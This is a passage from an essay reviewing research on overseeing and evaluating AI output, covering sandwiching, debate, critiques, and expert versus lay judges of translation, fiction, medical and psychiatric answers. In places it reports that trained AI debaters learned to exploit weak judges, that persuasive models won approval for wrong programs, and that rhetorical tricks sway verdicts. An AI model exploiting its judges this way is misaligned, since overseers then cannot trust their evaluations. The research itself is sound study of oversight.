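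The judges in these experiments worked alone, but researchers have also tested whether assistance can make up for a judge's lack of knowledge or time. One such test is called "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between a non-expert's and an expert's. The non-expert, who can neither do the task nor supervise the model unaided, uses some method of assistance to try to get good work out of it. Experts take part only at the end, when they check the result. According to *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), success is measured by how close non-expert supervision comes to expert supervision.

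In the 2022 experiment that began this line of work, Bowman and colleagues had people simply chat with an AI model that was often wrong, then answer difficult multiple-choice questions. They did better than either the model alone or people working without it. Participants said they had cross-examined the model, and the researchers thought this contributed to the improvement.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that, on the questions of factual knowledge, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The same pattern appeared in a replication. The gain might have come from people simply answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

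A made-up example shows how far that strategy can go. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses among four options on the others, so that she scores 55% alone. The model scores 75%, and is equally accurate on the questions she knows and the ones she doesn't. If she answers what she knows and copies the model otherwise, the pair scores

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.85

The judge has beaten the model by ten points, but she caught none of its errors by judging its arguments. With a model that scores 95%, the same strategy gives 97%, an advantage of only two points. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything she knows. Recchia and colleagues also conclude from the data that the human advantage shrinks as models improve.

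They also ran two experiments designed so that participants could rely little on their own knowledge. In the first, 192 participants discussed specialised questions with GPT-4, which got 75% of them right. The participants knew that it was usually but not always correct. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which helped on the questions the model had got wrong but gave no overall advantage. In the second experiment, people read long answers from the same model and checked them online. Some also received a research plan written by the model, but this gave no overall advantage either. Participants in both groups became more confident in the model's answers, including wrong ones, after doing their own research, so a committee that searches the web for support may also become more confident in a wrong answer.

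### Two systems arguing before a weaker judge

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge with less knowledge picks the winner. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 on the assumption that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. The judge might know nothing about fluconazole, but if one debater claims that it doesn't affect warfarin, the other can quote the warning on the label.

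*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixed record since then. In early tests, short debates about reading passages did not make judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues had the first clear success in 2023, when they gave the debaters a story that the judge couldn't see. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer assigned by the experimenters. The assigned answer is right half of the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would score 50%. Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancy.

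Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with AI advisers of different strengths. Judges were less accurate with a stronger single adviser, because they agreed with it more often whichever side it argued. They were more accurate when the debaters were stronger. Persuasive skill seems to do less harm when an equally skilled opponent argues the other side.

These successes depended on a hidden text, which favors the debater whose side it supports because she can quote from it. When Kenton and colleagues removed that advantage, debate didn't consistently beat simply asking the judge the question. Elasky and colleagues later found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

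Carro and colleagues ran the largest of the recent tests with people, with 507 participants across five experiments. The questions concerned ten technologies that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. In the debate group, participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters had no text that was hidden from the participants. Their judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant change (p = 0.028). In the consultancy group, accuracy did not really change (51.3% to 48.8%).

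The debate group's improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the group started below the 50% that guessing would give and finished not far above it. It also started ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to rise. Weighting several judges' votes by their confidence did better, at 65.3%, but letting the judges discuss the case added nothing. When people were at least 85% confident in a verdict, they were correct 75% of the time, but only 28% of verdicts reached that level.

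Debate helped AI judges much less. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance, and a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three. When all the judges on a panel were copies of one model, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one. Panels of different models showed the opposite tendency. These results give little support for replacing human judges with cheap models that watch debates.

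A second experiment from the same month gave less encouraging results about human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI models debate who was guilty in four detective stories. In most debates, they told one side to use one of four rhetorical tricks: extra length, jargon, a logical fallacy or repeated emphasis on its opening facts. The side using the trick was sometimes accusing the true culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Each of 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit. The tricks moved verdicts toward the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The experiment was too small to show which of the tricks worked.

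Only 30% of participants could identify which side had used a trick, and those who could were less likely to vote for that side. Participants who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This difference may reflect who those participants were more than what they paid attention to, but a buyer could easily try asking evaluators to name the evidence behind each verdict.

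The researchers also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the true culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when she spoke second. But the speaking order was fixed within each story, so this compares two stories with two others, and one pair may have been easier. The main result also needs some caution, because the researchers kept only tricks that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges. The researchers show that a debater can exploit human judges on purpose, but they didn't test whether models learn to do so in training, or whether the same tricks would have worked even better without an opponent.

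Carro and colleagues cite 2026 work in which debate training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. They also cite a study in which debate training reduced such exploitation compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes 2025 experiments with four oversight games. For a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but success declined in all four games as the system grew stronger.

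### Critiques and evidence

A critique is a cheaper kind of help. An AI model points out flaws in an answer, and the judge decides whether they are real. The clinic's accountant wouldn't have to know about the warfarin interaction if a critique identified it and included a source to check. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested the idea on computer code in 2024 with a model called CriticGPT. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT did better than individual human reviewers, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. If that holds generally, it is a problem for assisted judging, because the person adds cost without improving the result.

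Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, looked for a way to divide the work between people and AI so that the person does add something. Their judges marked 1,918 sentences from the answers of Gemini, Google's AI model, as accurate or not. Especially careful human raters supplied the correct labels. Ordinary raters working alone with a search engine were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among them was right 80.6%. An AI fact-checker, which searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict, was right 87.7% of the time.

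The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is small because people handled only 15% of the sentences and were only about 11 points more accurate on them.

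The researchers then gave the raters help from the same fact-checker in ten forms. When raters saw its explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. When they saw only the search results and quotations, they did better where the AI was right without doing worse where it was wrong, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. As raters gained practice, however, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of help began to make them less accurate.

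So the help that worked left the judgement to the person. It depended on the AI being less certain when it was more likely to be wrong, which a buyer can't assume of a product whose confidence nobody has tested. We can also learn little from the experiment about work such as a staffing plan, which nobody can verify with a search.

### From single answers to a choice of model

Nearly all of these experiments measure how often a judge is right about one answer. A chooser wants to know which system is better, and skill at the first doesn't guarantee success at the second. Suppose a system gives right answers a share c of the time, and a judge accepts its right answers at a rate a and its wrong ones at a rate f. The system's approval is then

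approval = a × c + f × (1 − c)

A poor judge might accept 70% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, whichever system wrote them. She would then approve 60% of answers from a system that is right 60% of the time, and 57.5% from one that is right 50% of the time. The better system still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 2.5. To separate the two by two standard errors, she would need to mark about 3,100 answers from each system, while someone with the answer key would need about 200. That is much more work but still possible, so a weak judge can make a sound choice if her error rates are the same for both systems.

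Wen and colleagues' results suggest that judges may not favor the more accurate product. In their programming task, judges accepted 29.6% of the untrained model's wrong programs and 47.9% of the trained model's. As an illustration, suppose a plain product has the first rate, a persuasive one has the second, and judges accept 80% of right programs from either. If the plain product is right 60% of the time and the persuasive one 50%, the plain product gets 59.8% approval and the persuasive one gets 64.0%. The plain product would have to be right 68% of the time to match that approval rate. A committee that chose by approval would therefore pick the less accurate product, and marking more programs would only make it more confident in that choice.

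A judge can be accurate on single answers and still be unable to tell which system is better. Someone who accepts every answer is right as often as the system is, which would have been 75% of the time on Recchia and colleagues' questions. But she would approve 100% of any system's answers, so her approval rates can't be used to compare systems. Reporting only the accuracy of assisted judges can hide this problem, which is a good reason to also ask how often they accept wrong answers.

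In Carro and colleagues' debates, both sides were copies of the same model, so neither was better at arguing. The results therefore don't answer Levy's objection to letting rival products debate each other.

A developer or buyer who has questions with known answers can score the systems against the answer key and doesn't need a judge. The results of these experiments are useful for work without a key only if judges behave similarly on it. Judges could easily do worse on a research plan, which nobody can check by running it or looking up the answer. The keys also depend partly on people, untimed readers in one case and careful raters in another.

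None of the experiments above asked judges to choose between two AI models whose accuracies were known to differ. The closest compared models before and after training. Approval was 6 to 14 points higher for the trained models, although they were hardly more correct. Outside AI, *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports a more direct test of choosing between candidates. Fifteen practitioners, each with at least two years' experience of running A/B tests, tried to predict the outcomes of 50 real ones. They were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance, and 49.3% of the time when they felt confident. A majority vote got 24 of the 50 right.

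The paper attributes the vote's failure to an error the practitioners shared, but the score alone can't establish this, because a vote among people guessing independently would also score near half. An AI judge that abstained on half the tests did somewhat better, with a kappa of 0.31 against the real outcomes, but the confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 0.56. The known answer here is what users did, which may differ from what served them well. Still, experience didn't help these practitioners tell which version of a web page would win, and developers often choose between versions of a model that differ just as little.

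## Experts and laypeople judging the same outputs

Those practitioners were forecasting what users would do, which is a different skill from judging a translation, a page of fiction or a piece of medical advice. In these fields, researchers have given the same outputs to experts and laypeople, and the two groups often disagree.

Shared bias, different standards and random error could each produce a gap between expert and lay judgments, but the lay verdicts would look different in each case. If laypeople miss errors that experts catch, they should be too generous, especially to work with many errors, and most of them would change their verdict once someone pointed the errors out. If they notice the same things as the experts but value them differently, they would keep their preference even then and give other reasons for it. If they choose more or less at random, they would show little agreement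 with one another, and each side would win about half the time over many items.

### A claim of human parity in translation

In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached "human parity" in translating news from Chinese into English. Bilingual crowd workers had scored single sentences from 0 to 100. Under one of the team's definitions, a machine reaches parity when its scores do not differ significantly from those of human translations. Weak evaluators make that test easier to pass, because random error and leniency make real differences harder to detect.

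In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) repeated the comparison using Microsoft's published translations. They suspected three faults in the original test. Half of the Chinese sentences were themselves translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler. The crowd workers might not notice subtle mistakes, and they saw the sentences in random order, so they could not catch mistakes that are apparent only when a sentence is read after the one before it.

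The new test had five evaluators: two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology with no qualification in translation. They read 49 articles in order and ranked three versions of each sentence: the human translation, Microsoft's and Google Translate's. One of the researchers finished only 18 articles. The TrueSkill rating method turned the rankings into scores, which the table gives for the articles first written in Chinese.

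| Translation | Professionals' score | Non-experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.25 | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | 1.20 | 0.94 |
| Google Translate | −3.46 | −2.27 |

The professionals put the human translation significantly ahead of Microsoft's. The non-experts also put it first, but not by a significant margin. Both groups placed Google Translate far behind. The non-experts could therefore recognise a clearly worse system and had trouble only in telling the two good translations apart, as a buyer would with a shortlist of good products.

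The non-experts also agreed with one another less, with a kappa of 0.13 against 0.25 for the two professionals, so their verdicts probably contained more random error. But random error alone should shrink every gap by about the same proportion. The non-experts' gap between Microsoft and Google was 69% as large as the professionals', while their gap between the human translation and Microsoft was only 37% as large. This suggests that they missed subtle errors in particular, though the evidence is weak because there were only five evaluators. One of the professionals was also a native speaker of English and none of the non-experts was, so some of the difference may come from command of English rather than training in translation.

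An earlier project, which Toral and Castilho's team cite, had similar results. In all 11 of its languages, crowd workers gave machine translations higher marks than professional translators did, and corrected very little when they had the chance.

The results depended on the test material as well as the evaluators. On articles first written in English, Microsoft's system scored slightly higher than the human translator, though not significantly. Läubli and colleagues, working with the same Microsoft data, found that evaluators preferred the human translation more strongly when they judged whole documents instead of single sentences. Expert evaluators help less when the test leaves out context they need.

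### Counting errors instead of giving marks

The annual WMT competition compares translation systems from companies and universities. In 2020, crowd workers judged translations into English, and a mix of researchers and translators judged translations out of English. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues at Google attribute WMT's lack of an all-professional panel to its budget. They paid professional translators to judge the 2020 outputs again for Chinese to English and English to German. Each language pair had ten sets of translations, two or three of them by people.

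The professionals used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). In this method, evaluators highlight each error in a segment (usually a sentence), up to five, and label its type and severity. They don't give an overall mark. The researchers then add up penalty points, so a lower score is better.

| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to analyse | 25 |
| Major error, a real mistake in translation or grammar | 5 |
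| Minor error, a smaller imperfection | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Purely subjective objection | 0 |

A sentence with a wrong number, a clumsy phrase and an odd quotation mark would score 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1. A missing comma that changes the meaning counts as a major error. Freitag's team tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings with clear differences between systems. A hospital that translates drug leaflets might want a higher weight.

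To separate the effect of the method from the effect of the judges, the team also had crowd workers and a second group of professionals rate the same translations on a plain scale from 0 to 6. The second group shared no members with the MQM group, yet their rankings were almost the same. For Chinese to English, the order of all ten translations matched apart from one tie. For English to German, two adjacent translations swapped places. The crowd workers used the same scale as the second group but produced quite different rankings, so the gap comes mainly from who did the judging. The professionals had an advantage because three of them rated each segment, compared with one crowd worker. But each crowd average was based on well over a thousand ratings, which should have removed most of the random error.

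The scores suggest that crowd workers went wrong by overlooking errors. They gave the best human translation into German 5.31 on average, close to the professionals' 5.16, but they gave the weakest machine translation 4.85, while the professionals gave it 3.32. The more errors a translation had, the more the crowd's score exceeded the professionals'.

Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. WMT's crowd workers scored one human translation from Chinese and ranked it below all eight machine systems. WMT's researchers and translators had some training but made a similar mistake, ranking one of the human translations into German last out of ten, while the professionals ranked it third.

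### What a buyer would have chosen

These figures show how good a system each group of judges would have picked. The table gives the MQM score of the machine translation system that each group ranked first, along with the best and average scores among the machine systems for that language pair.

| Languages | Judges | Their first choice | Its MQM score | Best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
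| Chinese to English | WMT's crowd workers | VolcTrans | 5.03 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| Chinese to English | Google's crowd workers | THUNLP | 5.34 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| English to German | WMT's researchers and translators | OPPO | 2.25 | 2.02 | 2.41 |
| English to German | Google's crowd workers | Tohoku-AIP-NTT | 2.02 | 2.02 | 2.41 |

The crowd picked the best system in two of three cases, and in the third it picked one that was no better than a random choice. WMT's success with Chinese depended on adjusting for how strict each rater was. Without that adjustment, the crowd would have chosen DeepMind's system, which the professionals ranked sixth of eight.

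Choosing the wrong machine would have made fairly little difference here, because most of the entrants were strong and close in quality. THUNLP's translations had about 6% more penalty points than the best machine's. But the best machine translation from Chinese had 47% more penalty points than the better human one, so a publisher who dismissed its translators because of the crowd's ratings would have lost much more quality than one who licensed the wrong software. These systems are from 2020, and the percentages shouldn't be applied to current products.

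Freitag and Foster's team also checked the competition's automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations without a human judge. Most of them agreed with the MQM rankings better than WMT's human scores did. The metrics that could outperform the crowd workers used embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning learned from large amounts of text. A developer could therefore have got better rankings for less money by replacing the crowd workers with one of these programs. But the researchers could only discover this by comparing both with the professionals' marks, so somebody still had to pay experts once.

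### Fiction, where no answer key exists

It is much less clear that the expert's verdict is correct for fiction than for translation, where a translator can point to the wrong word. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American programmes for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), a postgraduate degree in creative writing. The writers imitated 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Margaret Atwood, in passages of up to 450 words. Three AI models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions, which consisted of 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of what should happen.

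For a second round, the researchers fine-tuned 30 versions of GPT-4o, training each one further on the complete works of a different living author.

The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated readers in the United States and Britain. Each judge saw one human and one AI passage without labels and said which was better written. For a separate question, the judges also saw the original and said which passage was closer to the author's style.

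| Round and question | AI chosen by writers | AI chosen by readers | Odds ratio, writers | Odds ratio, readers | Kappa, writers | Kappa, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, quality | 27% | 57% | 0.13 | 1.82 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Prompting, style | 29% | 51% | 0.16 | 1.06 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 58% | 70% | 1.87 | 5.42 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned, style | 74% | 80% | 8.16 | 16.65 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

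An odds ratio above 1 means that the group favoured AI. These ratios make a preference look stronger than the vote shares do, because the analysis counts each comparison twice, once for the AI passage and once for the human one, which squares the ordinary odds. When writers chose the fine-tuned model 57.8% of the time, the ordinary odds were 0.578/0.422, or about 1.37, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.87 when squared.

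With prompting alone, the two groups disagreed about whether the AI or the human wrote better. They would also have disagreed about which AI model to use, with writers clearly favoring Claude and general readers favoring GPT-4o and Claude about equally. Writers chose Claude's passage over the human one 43% of the time, and GPT-4o's and Gemini's only 19% of the time. General readers chose GPT-4o's 62% of the time, Claude's 60% and Gemini's 50%. This comparison is indirect because each model competed against different human passages.

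All three models date from 2024, as does the version of GPT-4o that the researchers fine-tuned. Writers might judge a current model differently, so the gap between the two groups is more informative than how often either group chose AI.

### Why readers and writers differed

General readers barely agreed on which passages were of higher quality, with a kappa of 0.08 in the first round. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, because Chakrabarty and colleagues required a written explanation for each choice and excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. The readers may have had different tastes, or they may have guessed when passages seemed equally good to them.

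Random choice can't explain the overall result, though. If all the readers had been guessing, the AI would have won about 50% of the comparisons. It won 57%, far more than chance would produce with so many votes. The average reader slightly preferred the AI's prose, and this preference mattered little in any single verdict but becomes decisive when many readers vote. If 101 readers each have a 57% chance of independently choosing the AI passage, the majority will choose it more than 90% of the time.

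The judges' written explanations suggest that much of this lean is a matter of taste. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), lay judges mostly praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations (126 words on average against 79), quoted more from the text, and discussed the narrator's point of view and how the imagery served the theme. In one pair, an expert admired a narrator's odd, internet-soaked voice because it made the character believable. A lay judge also noticed the voice, but had to reread the passage and preferred the other one for its simple language. Another lay judge complained of "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for writing long sentences.

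Clichés are a less certain case. A program that detects AI-written text flagged 97% of the prompted passages. The more machine-like a passage scored on this detector, the less the writers liked it, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. General readers showed no such dislike, perhaps because they didn't notice the clichés or didn't mind them. The detector flagged only 3% of the AI passages produced after fine-tuning, and the writers began to prefer the AI.

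The writers' verdicts also need some caution. The writers had trained in similar programmes, so their higher agreement may partly reflect a shared taste for the prose those programmes teach. They had also written the passages that the AI was competing against. Experts may also start to judge like laypeople when they mark ten pairs in a row. In interviews afterwards, one writer said she had looked mainly for readability, and worried that she had chosen the easier text over the more unusual one.

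### Two papers with different conclusions

The two papers appear to contradict each other on whether the gap between expert and lay judgments persists after fine-tuning. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant difference between experts and 131 lay judges, and suggested that fine-tuning makes AI writing "indistinguishable even to trained writers". The study with 516 readers found that general readers still favoured the AI by a wider margin than the writers did (p = 0.00006 for quality).

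The papers share the same 28 writers, 50 authors, three models and design, with 150 pairs in the first round and 90 in the second, so they are not independent tests. The smaller study had five lay judges per pair and reduced their votes to a majority verdict, which left only 90 lay verdicts to compare with 90 expert ones. The AI won 69% of the lay verdicts and 62% of the expert ones, but with samples of that size, the gap would have had to be about 14 points to be significant. The larger study had 21 general readers per pair and analysed each vote separately. It found a gap of 12 points, which the smaller study could easily have missed.

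The larger study is therefore the better guide, and the gap narrowed but did not disappear. But both rest on few texts. The fine-tuned models produced one passage per author, so all the second-round results depend on 30 AI passages.

Counting majority votes also explains why the smaller study reports a stronger expert preference in the first round. Individual writers chose the human passage about 73% of the time. If three writers with that preference vote independently, their majority chooses the human passage about 82% of the time, close to the 82.7% in the paper.

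### Medical answers

The warfarin example suggests that laypeople would do worst on medical questions. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested this using 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public. GPT-3 answered the same questions, and four physicians marked each AI answer as accurate, perhaps accurate or inaccurate. The researchers combined these marks and labelled 56% of the AI answers "high accuracy" and the rest "low accuracy". They then ran three experiments with 100 laypeople in each.

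In the first, participants tried to tell whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer, and were correct about half the time. In the second, they rated the answers without knowing the source.

| Lay ratings | Accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trust, out of 5 | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice, out of 5 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
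| Understood the answer, out of 5 | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

The less accurate answers did at least as well as the doctors' on every measure, although the differences were significant only for understanding. Lay approval would be little help to a buyer. If laypeople accept 95% of accurate answers and 87% of less accurate ones, improving a system's accuracy from 56% to 80% would raise its approval only from 91.5% to 93.4%.

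One of the questions shows why. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". GPT-3's answer sounds careful, and a reader who doesn't know the cause would see no sign that it is wrong.

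The case against the laypeople is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Some answers were labelled "low accuracy" even though no physician had called them wrong, because three ratings of "maybe" and one of "yes" were enough for that label. The physicians may also have been too harsh. When six other physicians compared AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy, strength or completeness. Three physicians who did know the source rated the AI answers lower on all three measures, and all three were among the four who had supplied the accuracy labels.

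With so few physicians, the contrast may partly reflect who was in each group. But if it reflects bias, the laypeople who rated AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers agreed with the experts who judged blind. Laypeople also reacted to the source. In the third experiment, they trusted the accurate AI answers more when they believed a doctor had written them, but the label made no significant difference to their trust in the less accurate ones. A buyer who hires experts should therefore remove the product names before the experts judge the outputs.

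GPT-3 is also far older and weaker than the models now on sale. A current model would make fewer mistakes, but this experiment gives no reason to think laypeople would be better at spotting those that remain.

### What each group looks for

The participants in that experiment rated answers on questions the researchers had chosen. Szymanski and colleagues instead asked people to write their own criteria for judging AI output in nutrition and mathematics teaching. They interviewed experts in each field and laypeople who had sought help in it. Each person wrote criteria twice, first after reading only the request to the AI and again after seeing its answer.

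The experts asked for correct facts and for explanations that would prevent misconceptions and stay useful in the long run. Laypeople cared more about whether they could use the answer soon and whether it was well presented. Suppose someone with kidney disease asks for a week of meals. A dietitian might require the plan to limit potassium to protect the patient's health, while the patient might reasonably ask for a shopping list.

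Experts added criteria when they saw errors in the AI's answers, while laypeople added them when they felt something was missing. This fits the idea that laypeople miss errors, since a person can notice a missing shopping list without knowing anything about potassium. The interviews cover only two fields, though, and they show what people say they want, not which system they would choose.

In the second round, after seeing the output, the experts, laypeople and AI models that Szymanski's team tested all focused more narrowly, writing criteria about features present in the answer. A dietitian who has just read a well-organised meal plan may think about its organisation and forget to ask about potassium. Experts often thought of their most distinctive criteria when they had read only the request, so a buyer would benefit from collecting those criteria before showing the experts any product.

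### When lay preference is the right standard

One way to decide whose verdict should count is to ask whether the layperson would change her mind if she knew what the expert knows. Someone who preferred the reassuring warfarin answer would reject it on learning that it could make a patient bleed. She wanted a safe answer but could not tell which one was safe. Most readers of a translated news story would likewise reject the translation on learning that it got a number wrong. In such cases, lay approval is a poor measure of what laypeople themselves want.

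The reader who disliked the long sentences would probably not change her mind if told that Wallace wrote that way on purpose. She might agree that the imitation was good and still not want to read it. If a publisher hopes to sell to readers like her, her preference is the right standard for judging whether they will enjoy the book. Chakrabarty and colleagues make a similar point when they treat their general readers as typical of the book-buying public. They also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI. A literary magazine that wants to publish unusual new voices has a better reason to ask the writers.

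Even for a commercial publisher, these experiments measure only part of the relevant preference. A style that readers enjoy for 450 words may become tiresome over 300 pages. None of the readers knew which passages came from a machine, and some might have chosen differently if they had. Readers need no training in literature to tell whether a book tires them or whether they care who wrote it, so a better test would be to give them the whole book and tell them who wrote it.

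Many purchases involve both kinds of quality. The laypeople in the medical experiment found the doctors' answers harder to understand. They are the best judges of that, and it matters because an answer that patients can't follow does them little good. But a buyer who treats clarity as a sign of accuracy misreads their ratings. The clinic could ask its pharmacist to reject any product that gives dangerous advice, then let the receptionists choose among the rest.

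## How far experts, and AI models standing in for them, agree

The clinic's plan to let its pharmacist reject dangerous products works only if another competent pharmacist would reject the same ones. The two groups of professional translators came close to that level of agreement, and the trained writers agreed with one another much more than general readers did. A buyer who knows how closely specialists agree can judge how far her choice of product depends on which one she hired, although specialists can agree and still be wrong, and disagreement may only reflect different standards.

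### Three psychiatrists

Psychiatry is a hard case because no laboratory test can settle whether an answer was good. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health problems. The messages varied in how serious the problem was and how openly the writer described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 wrote 90 answers each. After spending 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practising, the psychiatrists each rated every answer alone, from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it.

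| Quality | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Psychiatrists needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 32 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 16 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 14 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 12 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | 12 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 9 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 | 8 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 8 |

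Jafari and colleagues class an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) below 0.40 as poor, and every quality falls below that threshold when only one psychiatrist marks the answers. Even for correctness, differences between the answers accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in marks.

They report that answers about suicide and self-harm divided the panel most, but in their figures answers about hallucinations divided it very slightly more. Marks for hallucinations lay 0.602 points from the panel's average, compared with 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm. Answers about attention deficit disorder (ADHD) divided the panel least, at 0.461. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant (p = 0.022), but it is only about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale. The psychiatrists therefore disagreed a good deal on every topic, and somewhat more on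 those where a mistake would be most dangerous.

In interviews afterwards, the three psychiatrists described different ideas of a good answer. Psychiatrist A first checked whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed it if it couldn't. Psychiatrist B worried that a safe but cold answer would make the person close the chat and never seek help. Psychiatrist C cared about the user's culture and circumstances. C gave high marks for boundaries only when the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, while A required only that the answer not claim to be therapy and that it suggest professional help.

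Suppose a clinic is choosing between a chatbot that always gives this reminder and one that refers people to a doctor without it. C would mark the second one down, while A might rate them equally. B said of the difficulty, "There's no blood test for a good response."

### Whether a larger panel would help

Jafari and colleagues argue that neither averaging nor a larger panel can resolve this kind of disagreement. That is partly a claim about statistics, and there it goes too far. If the panel members are a random draw from the profession, the ICC for the average of k of them is

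ICC of average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

The last column of the table shows how many psychiatrists, by this formula, would bring the average to 0.75, which Jafari and colleagues call excellent. Active listening would need eight and boundaries would need 32. At 0.75, a second panel of the same size would give much the same marks.

Their argument about what such an average means is stronger. If a third of psychiatrists insisted on an explicit reminder, a large panel's average mark would reliably reflect that third, yet hardly any psychiatrist would hold the standard it implied. Jafari and colleagues therefore call averaging a policy choice. They also doubt the value of having the experts talk until they agree, since the result might show only that one of them had yielded.

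The low ICCs also overstate the problem for someone comparing products. The form of ICC in the table penalises differences in strictness, and A gave 4.19 on average while C gave 3.64. If both mark every product, that difference cancels out. On boundaries, C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers (92%) and so barely distinguished between them. That rate is close to the 96% that Jafari and colleagues emphasise for the answers A had marked 4, so knowing A's mark barely helps to predict C's.

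Jafari and colleagues also report a negative Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries, −0.203. Alpha compares the disagreement within each item with the disagreement expected if all the marks were shuffled. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They take the negative value to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But a fixed difference in strictness can also make alpha negative. If A gave every answer a 4 and C gave every answer a 2, alpha would be strongly negative even though their marks didn't depend on the answers.

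One part of the paper's description of C is also doubtful. It says that 5 was the best mark on every scale, but later that high marks on the two harm scales meant more harm. C's averages on those scales were 4.73 and 4.78. If 5 meant the most harm, C rated nearly every answer as extremely harmful, which is hard to believe. If 5 meant the least harm, C was the most lenient of the three about harm, not the consistently severe judge the paper describes.

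With only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, the study can't show how common each outlook is. Each psychiatrist marked every answer only once, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency, which a second round of marking would have revealed. The interviews are good evidence that different standards explain much of the rest, especially on boundaries. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their outlook before they start and reporting marks separately for each outlook. A crisis line could then rely on the experts whose outlook fits its work.

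### Whether experts can state their standards

Declaring a standard in advance helps only if experts can describe the standard they use. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tested this with nine experts, three from language research and six from the IT industry. The experts scored AI-written business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size, and later described their backgrounds, wrote down their criteria and explained their scores on some examples.

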